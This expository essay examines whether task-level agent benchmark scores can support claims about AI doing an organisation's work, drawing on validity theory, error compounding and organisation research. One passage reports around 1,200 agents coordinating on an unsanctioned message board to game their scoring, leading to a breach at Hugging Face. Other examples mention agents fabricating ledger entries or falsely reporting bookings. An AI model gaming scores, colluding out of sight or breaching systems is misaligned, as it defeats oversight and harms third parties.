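# Whether Task-Family Agent Benchmarks Can Support Conclusions About Organisation-Level Capability

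## What is being measured and what is being concluded

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or office software. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for such agents and a method of grading the results. The tasks are mostly separate pieces of work, such as repairing a fault in a program, refunding a customer or drafting a report. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often take the scores as evidence that AI can do entire jobs. Some go further and speak of AI doing the work of whole organisations. Whether a score supports such a claim depends on what the benchmark measures and on which of several different claims the reader means.

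### One task and its score

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines a task from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software-engineering work, in which an agent must upload a list of users to cloud storage. The agent receives a file named users.csv, login credentials, a local imitation of a cloud storage service and a written request like those software teams file for one another. It must produce a script that runs and a stored file whose rows match those of users.csv. The task ends before the script would be deployed. To pass, the agent must satisfy six automatic tests, which check that the script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place. None of the tests compares the stored rows with the original ones. Three altered scripts passed all six tests but failed when one more check was added.

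Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the usual terms for the parts of such a test. The upload job is a task, each attempt at it is a trial or run, and the six tests are the grader. The outcome is the state of the system at the end, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, and the same model may score differently in another scaffold. Tasks of the same kind that differ in detail form a task family. A suite is a benchmark, or a collection of benchmarks, made up of several families. For instance, a customer-support suite might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations.

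Graders can also fail good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, failed the test as written, and in the company's view gave the customer a better solution. (An airline might not share that view of "better", which is a first hint of how much a grade depends on whose interests the grader represents.)

Agents' results vary from run to run, so evaluators distinguish three rates. Pass@1 is the average success rate on one run. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on every run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. In Anthropic's example, p is 75%, so the chance of three successes in a row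 is about 42%. The chance of at least one success in three runs is above 98%.

An average score is not enough to work out pass^k for a whole suite. If an agent solves one task on 90% of runs and another on 50%, its pass@1 is 70%. Cubing that gives about 34%, but pass^3 is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, or about 43%. Which rate matters depends on the use. A high pass@k is enough for a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one, but pass^k is the relevant figure for a company that has to pay its staff correctly every month.

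### Three meanings of organisation-level capability

"AI can do the work of an organisation" may be a claim about one agent, a group of agents, or an existing company that uses AI. These claims concern three different things, none of which guarantees the others. Member competence is how well one agent works as a member of an organisation, among colleagues, rules and deadlines. Collective competence is how well a group of agents does the work of a team or company. Organisational effect is how much AI changes the output of an existing organisation of people.

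A bookkeeping agent has member competence if it asks the right manager for a missing receipt, respects its spending limit and finishes by the end of the month. Twenty copies of it working without human staff might still wait on one another for a decision that none of them has the authority to make. If the firm's sales depend on its factory's capacity, better bookkeeping may not change the firm's output.

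The reverse case is less hypothetical. Barres and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, around 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game the scoring of their work, which led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coordination on that scale is part of collective competence, though it falls well short of running a company. The agents also broke rules that any employee would have to keep, and no human organisation produced more as a result.

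Software can have an organisational effect without either kind of competence. In *The task is not the job* (Silicon Continent, April 2026), the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a nurse practitioner who, with AI helping to make diagnoses, may take on patients who once had to see a doctor. The clinic then treats more patients, even if the software cannot write to a colleague, keep an appointment or notice that a policy has changed.

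### The step from tasks to organisations

In July 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had shared with its staff a five-level scale for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human abilities. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and, at the top, organizations, defined as "AI that can do the work of an organization". Metz and Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, described level 3 agents as systems able to spend several days taking actions for a user, and wrote that OpenAI's executives considered the scale a work in progress. The company's leaders then placed its systems at level 1, close to level 2.

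OpenAI's scale is now a historical document, and agents have long since become products, but the scale still illustrates a common way of thinking. It ranks organisations above chatbots, as if more of the same ability led from one to the other. The published definitions include no test for the top level. They also don't specify which sense of organisation-level capability OpenAI meant, although the wording fits collective competence best.

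Hua and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, as part of a growing narrative about what agents can do. In that report, graders judged 47.6% of the outputs of the best model at the time to be as good as or better than industry experts' work. This finding is about outputs, but executives have made forecasts about occupations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Fox News that AI would eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

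Garicano quoted both forecasts in *The task is not the job*, his essay for Silicon Continent, and answered them by granting the technology and denying the conclusion. Employers buy jobs, he argues, and a job is a bundle of tasks. What matters is how cheaply a firm can separate one task from the rest. Where separation is cheap the bundle is weak, and AI takes the task away. Where it is expensive the bundle is strong: AI helps with a part, and a person still sells the whole service. Garicano names three conditions that strengthen a bundle:

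- Demand is unpredictable. A routine customer call may turn into a delicate one halfway through, and handing it back and forth between machine and person costs more than it saves.
- Doing one task improves another. A radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better.
- Nobody can tell the contributions apart. If AI drafts and a person signs, banks and regulators still need someone to hold responsible when the product turns out wrong.

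His main example comes from accounting. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. A decade later the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.6 million of them and projected 5% growth through 2034, but a 6% fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, while accountants apply tax law to particular clients, sign audits and carry the legal risk.

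Garicano's other argument concerns authority. Contracts and procedures never cover everything, so somebody must have the authority to decide the rest, which economists call residual decision rights. When an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day, a manager decides who goes first, and people accept the decision partly because the manager is accountable for it. An AI agent cannot be sued or fired. Garicano allows that AI could in principle acquire such standing, but the registries, licences and courts that give it to people took centuries to build. His earlier piece, *Luis Garicano career advice* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), describes a head of engineering at a factory who chooses staff and machines, plans the plant's layout, negotiates with workers and superiors, and finds the resources to do it all. Each of these decisions affects the others, and much of the knowledge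 behind them exists only in that plant.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's title suggests. The accounting figures show that a forecast based on exposure to automation was wrong for one occupation, in a decade that mostly predates capable agents. The growth to 2034 is itself a forecast. Silicon Continent also reports that employment of travel agents has fallen more than 60% from its peak, so losing tasks does sometimes mean losing jobs. The argument about authority concerns institutions and would hold even for an agent that made every decision perfectly, so it separates task scores from organisational effect without showing that AI lacks any competence. Amodei's position has moved closer to this view than the headline forecast implies. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, quotes him as saying in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining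 10 percent. The disagreement is then about what that 10 percent contains and how long it lasts.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

Part of the remainder comes from the circumstances of the work. Barres and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mercor and at Copenhagen Business School, distinguish technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains hard about a task once someone has supplied the goal, inputs and authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from the task's dependence on other people, activities, information and authority.

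In one example, a human-resources employee has to determine the service dates of a group of employees after a merger, meaning the dates from which the company counts their time employed. With the right documents and an agreed rule, this is little more than looking up a date. Inside the company, the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some of the information is confidential, so the employee cannot forward everything to everyone. A deadline is also approaching, so it matters whom the employee asks first.

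Technical and organisational difficulty vary independently. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally easy. Designing a clinical trial protocol is hard in both ways, while reading stock levels from a company's records system is easy in both. Organisational difficulty also does not simply grow with the number of people involved, since a large group whose members work independently needs little coordination.

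A typical benchmark task gives the agent a prompt, permission to act, and relevant information that is either attached or retrievable. Barres and colleagues describe this as holding the organisational setting at a "null value", and fewer than a quarter of the prominent benchmarks they examined are presented as having any organisational dimension. They concede that researchers sometimes need a fixed setting to isolate technical ability. The problem arises when a reader applies the score to a setting that the benchmark left out. An agent could set service dates without error in a test that supplies the documents and the rule, but its score would not show whether it would have found the consultant.

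### From a score to a decision

Educational testing has dealt with this kind of problem for decades, because schools and licensing bodies also use short tests to decide what people may do afterwards. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean and the actions people base on them, rather than of the test itself. On this view, the same score may justify one conclusion but not another.

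Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the stated ability. Messick identified two threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and omits important parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. For example, an agent benchmark is too easy for a model whose training data contained the answers, just as a reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage.

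Two narrower terms, coverage and predictive validity, describe evidence that bears on construct validity. Coverage is the share of the relevant work that a suite's tasks represent. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls this by its older name, content validity, and asks whether a tool-use benchmark samples the whole range of tool use or only the part that a program can easily score. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. A suite with good coverage can still predict badly, for instance because its graders miss serious errors. Prediction can also be good despite poor coverage, if performance on the included tasks happens to correlate with performance on the omitted ones.

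Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats interpreting a score as making an argument, a chain of inferences from the score to a statement or an action. Validating the interpretation means writing out the chain and testing its assumptions, and Kane warned especially about unstated ones. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the four inferences of his later framework as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Kane meant these as examples rather than a checklist, as *The interpretation-use argument* points out, but they fit agent benchmarks well. Suppose an agent scores 80% on a suite of bookkeeping and reporting tasks, and someone concludes that it could run a finance department.

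Scoring turns what the agent did into a number, on the assumption that the grader captures what matters about the work. An agent might balance an account by inventing an entry, and a grader that checks only the final balance would pass it, just as the six tests passed an upload with the wrong rows. The evidence for this step is the grading code or rubric, trials with deliberately wrong answers, and comparisons of automatic grades with accountants' judgements.

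Generalisation is the step from these tasks to others of the same kind. Kane pointed out that when a teacher reports that John got 60 on a placement test, the teacher treats the day, the room and the scorer as irrelevant. For an agent, the equivalents include the particular run and the wording of the prompt. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together suffice for this step: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one fixed population, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions can also suffice, but they usually require a larger sample. If the 80% means 40 successes in 50 independent tasks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. If the 50 tasks are variations on five templates, the uncertainty about a sixth template may be much larger.

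Extrapolation is the step from test tasks to real work, and the finance claim depends mostly on it. This step needs evidence of coverage, which means establishing what a finance department does in a year, including negotiations with the bank and disputes over another department's budget, and how much of that work the suite represents. It also needs evidence of predictive validity, which means following agents with known scores into actual departments and checking whether those with higher scores do better there. Organisational difficulty also belongs to this step. "Run a department" is a claim about collective competence, or about one agent that replaces a whole group, so even proof that the agent is a good junior colleague would not settle it.

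The last inference leads to a decision, and it needs evidence about consequences. Kane's example was an algebra test that assigns students either to calculus or to a remedial course. Even a perfect measure of algebra would not justify the system if the remedial course taught nothing. Cook and Hatala make the same point with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often does not help. A company deciding whether to hand its finances to an agent therefore needs to know what errors would cost, who would catch them, who would be liable, and how the arrangement compares with using its current staff. The same 80% might justify letting the agent draft reconciliations for review but not letting it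 release payments.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper on price indices for AI services, applies the four steps of such an audit to a capability scale based on ten benchmarks. Scoring failed because six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the test behaved differently for models from different release years, which can happen when newer models could have been trained on the questions. Generalisation was not established. Extrapolation passed, partly because capability on the scale rose with release date (rank correlation 0.88 across 757 models) and partly because it tracked two external criteria. The correlation with release date is weak support for any claim about work, since it shows only that newer models score higher.

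A pass at one step cannot make up for a failure at another. Kane later wrote that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that the links must first connect. In his notation, Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁), which means that two inferences can each be well supported when the sequence is not. This can happen because the studies behind them concern different things. A benchmark often tests a bare model, a company buys a product built on that model, and employees then correct the product's output before anyone relies on it. Legal research provides an example of a missing link. Vendors cited how their tools were built when advertising them as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or sources, but a later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

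The gap can also make the benchmark unnecessary. If a company tries the agent on its own ledgers for three months and has its own staff check the results, it may reach a well-founded decision without using the 80% figure.

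## How task success adds up, or fails to, in an organisation

A finance department closes its books each month through a long series of tasks, and one mistake can spoil the result. Predicting the department's output from task scores requires a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is multiplication, as for repeated runs of one task. If nobody repairs mistakes, a process of n independent steps, each with success rate p, succeeds with probability pⁿ. A process of twenty steps succeeds 36% of the time when each step has a 95% success rate, and 82% of the time when each has a 99% success rate.

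On these figures, an agent that scores 95% would fail most twenty-step processes, even though it looks nearly reliable. A seemingly small rise in benchmark score from 95% to 99% would more than double the number of these processes that succeed.

The overall success rate depends heavily on what counts as a step. A benchmark task may already contain dozens of actions, and its score then includes the chance of a slip in any of them. If each such task succeeds 95% of the time, monthly accounts made up of five tasks succeed 77% of the time, and accounts made up of a hundred succeed less than 1% of the time. Finding the number of tasks requires studying the organisation, since the benchmark contains no information about it.

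### Checking and shared errors

The least realistic assumption is that nobody repairs errors. If a checker examines every step and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the success rate of the process rises from 36% to about 82%. A second checker who also repairs 80% of errors, independently of the first, would raise it to 96%. But checkers can also introduce errors. If the first checker, working alone, spoils 1% of the steps that were right, the process succeeds only 67% of the time.

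A second checker adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. This is a risk when both are copies of one model, or when a model reviews its own work. Caban describes a similar problem in agent evaluation, where weaknesses in the tasks, simulated users and grading multiply. If these stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% survives, and biases shared by components from the same provider make even that estimate too optimistic.

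Correlation between the steps themselves can raise the share of processes that succeed. Suppose each process has 20 steps. Half of the processes are easy, with every step at 100%, and half are hard, with every step at 90%. The average step rate is still 95%, but 56% of the processes succeed, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half. If instead every process has ten steps at 100% and ten at 90%, only 35% succeed.

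If twenty steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole process could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. The rate is 95% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 0% if every run contains exactly one failure. An evaluator has to run whole processes or record which failures occur together to find out where in this range a process falls.

### Three forms of interdependence

How much a failure matters depends on how the organisation's tasks are connected. In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three forms of interdependence. With pooled interdependence, units work separately and contribute to a common result. With sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. With reciprocal interdependence, each unit's output is an input for the others.

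Goodman, Lerch and Mukhopadhyay (1994), in *Individual and Organizational Productivity*, used these forms to ask when a gain in one unit becomes a gain for the whole organisation. In a department store, whose units are largely separate, a more productive unit should raise the store's total. In a car plant, a faster body shop may not raise output unless later operations also speed up. In a bank, an improvement in one unit changes the work of others, and the net effect may or may not be a gain. They also expected the connection between unit and organisational gains to weaken as the number of links grows, since each link adds coordination and chances for error.

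Interdependence also determines whether an average score is a useful summary. For example, two agents might both average 80% over five task families, with Agent A succeeding 80% of the time on each family and Agent B always succeeding on four families and never on the fifth. If successes are independent, the two agents compare as follows.

| What the organisation needs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
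| Separate jobs, equally many from each family (share completed) | 80% | 80% |
| A product that requires one success from every family | 33% | 0% |
| One success from any of the five families | over 99.9% | 100% |

The average describes the work correctly only in the first row. Agent B may still be the better choice for the product in the second row, because a company could hire a person for the fifth family and let agent B do the rest. The product would then succeed as often as that person does. With agent A, the company would have to check the work in all five families.

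Even for pooled work, an average success rate can hide the risk of many failures at once. If 100 branches each employ a different person, and each person independently fails on 5% of days, about five branches fail on a typical day. If all the branches use copies of one agent, a shared weakness might make all 100 fail together on one day in twenty. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a company that can absorb five failures in a day may not survive 100.

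Reciprocal work doesn't fit the table, because nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take. An architect's change to a floor plan may force an engineer to recalculate the beams, and the new beams may force another change to the plan. If each revision leads to another with probability r, the expected number of revisions is 1/(1 − r). That is two when r is 50% and five when r is 80%. An agent that draws well from a complete brief but ignores what the engineer needs could get a high benchmark score and still increase r.

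Barres and colleagues explain that Thompson regarded the three forms as cumulative, so sequential work is also pooled, and reciprocal work is both sequential and pooled. They therefore classify a task by the most demanding form it involves. Sequential work requires people to synchronise their activities and manage hand-offs, while reciprocal work requires them to keep adjusting to one another. An agent that reaches the right recommendation may still lower the organisation's performance if it delays other people or creates unnecessary work for them.

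### O-rings and bottlenecks

The multiplication rule has a well-known counterpart in economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output, for processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks can reduce the value of the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on the day of its launch. Expected output is

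E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everything goes perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's full value that one worker's performance is expected to preserve. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins 5% of products, or one who always takes 5% off their value. A pass rate of 95% does not distinguish between these cases, because it counts failures without pricing them.

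In this formula, the benefit of improving one task depends on how well everyone performs the others. Raising one of twenty tasks from 95% to 99% adds 3.3 percentage points to the overall success rate if the other nineteen are at 99%, but only about half a point if they are at 90%. The same improvement in an agent is therefore worth about six times as much to the more careful organisation. Likewise, if software makes the other tasks more reliable, a careful person in the remaining task becomes more valuable, which is one way to reach the conclusion in the title of Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*.

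Kremer assumed that different workers' mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs are no substitute for a good one. His evidence was indirect. The model correctly predicts, for example, that secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, but Kremer acknowledged that each such fact might have other causes. The theory shows what happens when every task must succeed, but not how much of an economy's work is like that. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* extends the weak-link argument to chains of production that run from firm to firm.

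Speed has a similar problem. Amdahl's law, from computer design, gives the overall gain from accelerating part of a job. If the work that took a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. For example, if work that took 80% of the time becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the job would be only five times faster.

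The f in the formula is a share of time, and a suite that covers 80% of the tasks may cover much less of the time. If a contract takes two days of work and eight days of waiting for signatures, an agent that does the work ten times faster reduces the total from 10 days to 8.2. New work also reduces the gain. If reviewing the agent's output takes 10% of the original time, the 3.6-fold gain falls to 2.6-fold.

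Amdahl's law concerns one job from start to finish. When an organisation handles many jobs at once, the stage with the least capacity limits its total output. Goodman and colleagues illustrate this with the US Postal Service. If the automated section sorts letters faster but the delivery system cannot take more mail, the sorted letters pile up. A union agreement could have a similar effect if it required equal numbers of workers in the automated and manual sections even after machines had taken over more of the sorting.

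Gains can also disappear within a single job. A postal supervisor who completes forms faster processes no more mail if the time saved goes unused. Choosing better sorting programs, which is also part of the job, would raise output directly. Two agents with the same average score on a supervisor's tasks could therefore be worth very different amounts to the post office.

### What members know together

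The calculations above treat an organisation as a set of tasks with known success rates. Many organisation theorists think this leaves out what makes a firm capable. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982, *Skills* and the following chapter) argued that a firm may have all the ingredients of production, and even the recipe, and still be unable to produce. An airline needs pilots, aircraft and passengers, but it also needs coordination. For Nelson and Winter, this means that members correctly interpret the messages they receive and respond with the right work.

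A message in this sense may be an order, a clock or a half-built car that arrives at someone's station. The hand signal for "down a little more" is useless unless the crane operator recognises it. New employees usually speak the country's language, but they still have to learn which customer a nickname refers to, and what "promptly" and "too hot" mean in that plant.

Nelson and Winter called a firm's regular patterns of activity "routines". In their view, firms store most of their operating knowledge in routines and retain it by using it. No member has to know anyone else's job, and the firm's activity as a whole may be too complex for any chief engineer to direct.

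Routines also serve as a truce between people with different interests. For example, the official working day may run from nine to five, but little may get done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Colleagues plan around this, so a few who suddenly began following the official rules could disrupt the others. An agent with a perfect score for following written policy might cause the same disruption.

Nelson and Winter saw "substantial truth" in the idea that a firm's knowledge reduces to that of its members, but they objected that it undervalues the links that shared experience has created between those members. The argument does not claim that firms have knowledge beyond what is in their members' heads and files. Nelson and Winter also admitted that research laboratories and consultancies, whose main business is change, do not fit neatly into a theory of routine, so the argument is weaker for some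 of the knowledge work that companies would like to give to agents.

In *A multilevel approach to theory and research in organizations*, Kozlowski and Klein (2000) distinguish composition from compilation, which offers a way to decide when individual measurements add up. In composition, members contribute the same kind of thing in similar amounts, like the rowers in a racing boat, so an average or a sum represents the group well. In compilation, the contributions differ and the result depends on how they fit together. A baseball team, for example, may win through powerful hitting, or through excellent pitching with good fielding behind it, so the players' average ability only partly explains its results.

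Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. A sales team's total is the sum of its members' sales, even when some sell much more than others. One juror who refuses to agree can prevent a verdict, so the lowest value decides the outcome. In a tank crew, one very able member may be enough if the others take direction, in which case the highest value decides the outcome. The same group property can also arise in different ways in different teams, so a single formula may not work even for one kind of work.

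Kozlowski and Klein call recommendations about teams or organisations "atomistic fallacies" when they rest only on data about individuals. For example, evidence that people with higher cognitive ability perform better does not establish that a company will perform better if it hires more of them. They write that it might, but that the individual data do not directly support the inference. An average over task families raises the same difficulty, and a further one because it describes tasks, which are smaller units than people.

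### A precedent from office computers

In the early 1990s, researchers tried to explain a similar gap, known as the productivity paradox. American corporations had increased their data-processing budgets by about 12% a year for a decade, while the resulting productivity gains averaged less than 2%. *Organizational Linkages* (1994), a report by a US National Research Council panel, posed the problem with an example. If new workstations make the members of a group 10% more productive on average, when will the group gain 10%, and when will it gain more or less?

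The panel concluded that gains at one level do not translate simply into gains at higher levels, and that a single new technology for individuals almost never transforms an organisation's performance. One of its examples was a 1989 study, by Robert Kraut and colleagues, of a computerised record system for customer service representatives. The system sped up routine calls but made old or incomplete bills harder to handle. Supervisors, who audited completed transactions, had ten times as many to review and were no longer experts in the details of the work.

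The National Research Council panel concluded that the group made no net gain. In their chapter of the same volume, however, Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not weigh the gains against the losses or trace either to the organisation. The study is good evidence of how a gain can create work elsewhere, but it does not show how much of the gain remained.

The panel also recognised that poor measurement could explain some of the paradox, and that improvements can take a long time to appear in an organisation's combined output. US productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. Early figures on AI could be misleading for the same reasons.

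Success in a small team of agents is also uncertain evidence about a large one, because an organisation's features may not all scale at the same rate. The National Research Council panel compared organisations to boats: an accurate small model of a hull may not predict how the full-size boat performs. If a company cuts both its managers and its staff by 10%, for example, the number of units may fall more slowly, leaving each manager with more units to supervise.

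The panel disagreed about whether anyone could write down a general rule for combining productivity across levels. Some members wanted to develop a composition theory, ideally with mathematical functions that would predict how a change in one unit affects the others. They admitted that units of measurement were an obstacle, since an individual's output is often a count of products or services, while a firm combines different outputs through its accounts. Others expected this approach to fail and preferred to measure the performance of whole systems and study cause and effect at that level.

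### Redundancy, review and redesign

None of these arguments implies that an organisation needs nearly perfect members. Human companies have ways to limit the damage from their employees' mistakes. Goodman and colleagues describe traditional car plants that keep stocks of parts between stages and have separate repair areas, so that a fault in one place does not immediately stop the rest. Lean plants do without both. In one plant they studied, seats were scheduled to arrive an hour before workers needed them, in the order of the cars on the line. The most productive lean plants depend on solving problems quickly and on workers with several skills, who reduce the number of hand-offs.

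Detecting mistakes early reduces the work required as well as the number of failed products. In the earlier example of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, a finished product requires about 56 steps on average if nobody notices a mistake until the end and the process has to start over, but about 21 if someone notices every mistake at once and can repeat just that step.

Kremer analysed a harsher case, in which a mistake destroys the unfinished product but workers can avoid wasting further effort on it. The most reliable workers then belong at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more value. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if their work was acceptable. A company could likewise give agents the early stages, provided that someone can judge the work before passing it on.

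Software also weakens Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality, because running another copy of an agent is cheap compared with hiring a second chef. If each of the twenty steps gets two independent attempts, and someone can always recognise a successful one, the process succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. Programmers can often recognise success by running tests, but a company choosing between two negotiating strategies may not know for months which was better. A second attempt also doesn't help if it repeats the mistake in the first.

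Redesigning a system can achieve more than fixing problems within it. Goodman and colleagues discuss a company with a Scanlon plan. Under such a plan, committees collect employees' suggestions, and everyone receives a bonus when the whole unit's productivity improves. Employees usually begin by solving problems in the existing system and later propose changes to the system itself. At this company, one team's suggestion led to a new labelling process that saved a million dollars a year. By analogy, a firm that adopts agents need not give them the jobs people used to do. One agent could both draw the floor plan and calculate the beams. This would remove the exchange between architect and engineer, so the agent would not need to be good at it.

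Companies can also write down more of what their staff know. Nelson and Winter mention emergencies in which people without a pilot's skills landed small planes by following radioed instructions, and took this as evidence that people can put a surprising amount of unspoken knowledge into words when enough depends on it. A firm with many agents would have a strong incentive to write this knowledge down, because every copy could use the same instructions. The tasks in such a firm might differ considerably from those in today's suites, so the suites' scores could underestimate its agents as easily as overestimate them.

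## What the benchmarks cover

To measure coverage, a researcher needs a list of the work that people do. In the United States the usual list is O*NET, a government database that divides occupations into tasks and activities. O*NET includes work such as coordinating other people but, as Barres and colleagues point out, lists it as separate items, without the organisation in which it happens. A benchmark could therefore cover much of O*NET and still leave out most of the difficulty that comes from working in an organisation, so it helps to compare benchmarks with the conditions under which organisations work as well as with lists of occupations.

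### From benchmark tasks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to two taxonomies based on O*NET. The domain taxonomy sorts work by occupation. It starts with 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and branches into occupations and then tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill taxonomy sorts work by activity, regardless of occupation. It starts with four broad categories (information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others) and ends in 41 activities, such as getting information or working with computers.

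A language model, GPT-5, read each task's instructions alongside the taxonomy and picked every category that the task involved, so one task can count in several places. To save money, the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until further batches added almost no new categories. This left 10,288 tasks. Human annotators who checked some of the mappings agreed with the model about nine times in ten. Wang and colleagues then calculated

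coverage = categories with at least one task ÷ all categories in the taxonomy

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain taxonomy (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill taxonomy (85.4%). The skill figure is higher because the same activities recur in many occupations. For example, an agent has to get information whether it is shopping online or auditing a company.

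Individual benchmarks cover less. SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repairs, covers 13.0% of the domains and 17.1% of the skills. GDPval, which OpenAI designed for breadth, has the highest figures, at 47.8% and 58.5%. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain in *GDPval* that they chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. According to a conference presentation of *GDPval*, the full set has 1,320 tasks, or an average of 30 per occupation. OpenAI released only 220, or five per occupation, so Wang and colleagues could map only those. Artificial Analysis still uses the tasks to rank current models in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, where Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead.

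Wang and colleagues also counted the tasks in each category, because coverage does not depend on that number. Most tasks fall under computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples, although 88% of its work is digital. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, reports a larger annual US payroll for management ($1,326 billion) than for computing and mathematics ($564 billion).

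Wang and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of this, since developers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results. The same preference shows in the skills tested, which mostly involve getting information and working with computers. The tasks require very little interaction with other people, although this is part of almost every job.

The 88% figure is based on labels from a language model, which had to classify each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as either digital or physical, even tasks like calming an angry employee or negotiating with a supplier. The figure is evidence that most management work requires little physical labour, but not that an agent with a computer could do 88% of it.

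The 1.4% also depends on the sampling. Three benchmarks contain about two thirds of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sampled ones, so the percentage describes a collection in which benchmarks are weighted more equally than in the full set. Sampling alone is still unlikely to explain why the job family with such a large payroll has so few tasks.

### What one task can establish

Under the formula above, one task is enough to cover a category. Legal work has roughly 60 of the 19,179 mapped examples, but it adds as much to domain coverage as computing, which has thousands. Finding the expiry date in a lease may count towards legal work, but it doesn't show whether an agent could advise the tenant. Coverage also depends only on which tasks a benchmark contains, so it would stay the same if every agent failed every task.

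Success on one task, even a randomly drawn one, is weak evidence about the rest of its category. An agent that can do only 5% of the work in a category still has a 5% chance of passing. By the same reasoning, an agent that passes five out of five random tasks might have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 out of 30, the lower limit rises to about 90%. GDPval has these numbers of tasks per occupation, but experts chose its tasks rather than drawing them at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

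Adding tasks to a benchmark does not broaden its coverage if they all test the same part of a job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports an AI score of 0.85 for payroll and timekeeping clerks, based on three items that cover one of the occupation's six relevant activities. The score for economists, 0.88, is based on 114 items, but these cover only two of ten activities. The larger sample makes the economists' score more precise, but the other eight activities remain untested.

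Hua and colleagues observe that benchmarks often take the name of an occupation after sampling a small part of it, which makes it easy to overlook how little of the job they cover. They add that tasks of the same form can belong to different jobs. Compiling a table of figures from several reports may be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and the standards for good work differ between the two. Writing a grant review from a prepared file is also different work from writing one after searching the whole archive, because someone else has already chosen the evidence in the file.

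Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish relevant tasks, which belong to a category of work, from representative tasks, which must also have the scope, context and complexity of real work. They found that 27.0% of tasks require a single skill, 32.6% require four or more, and only 8.5% involve more than three job families.

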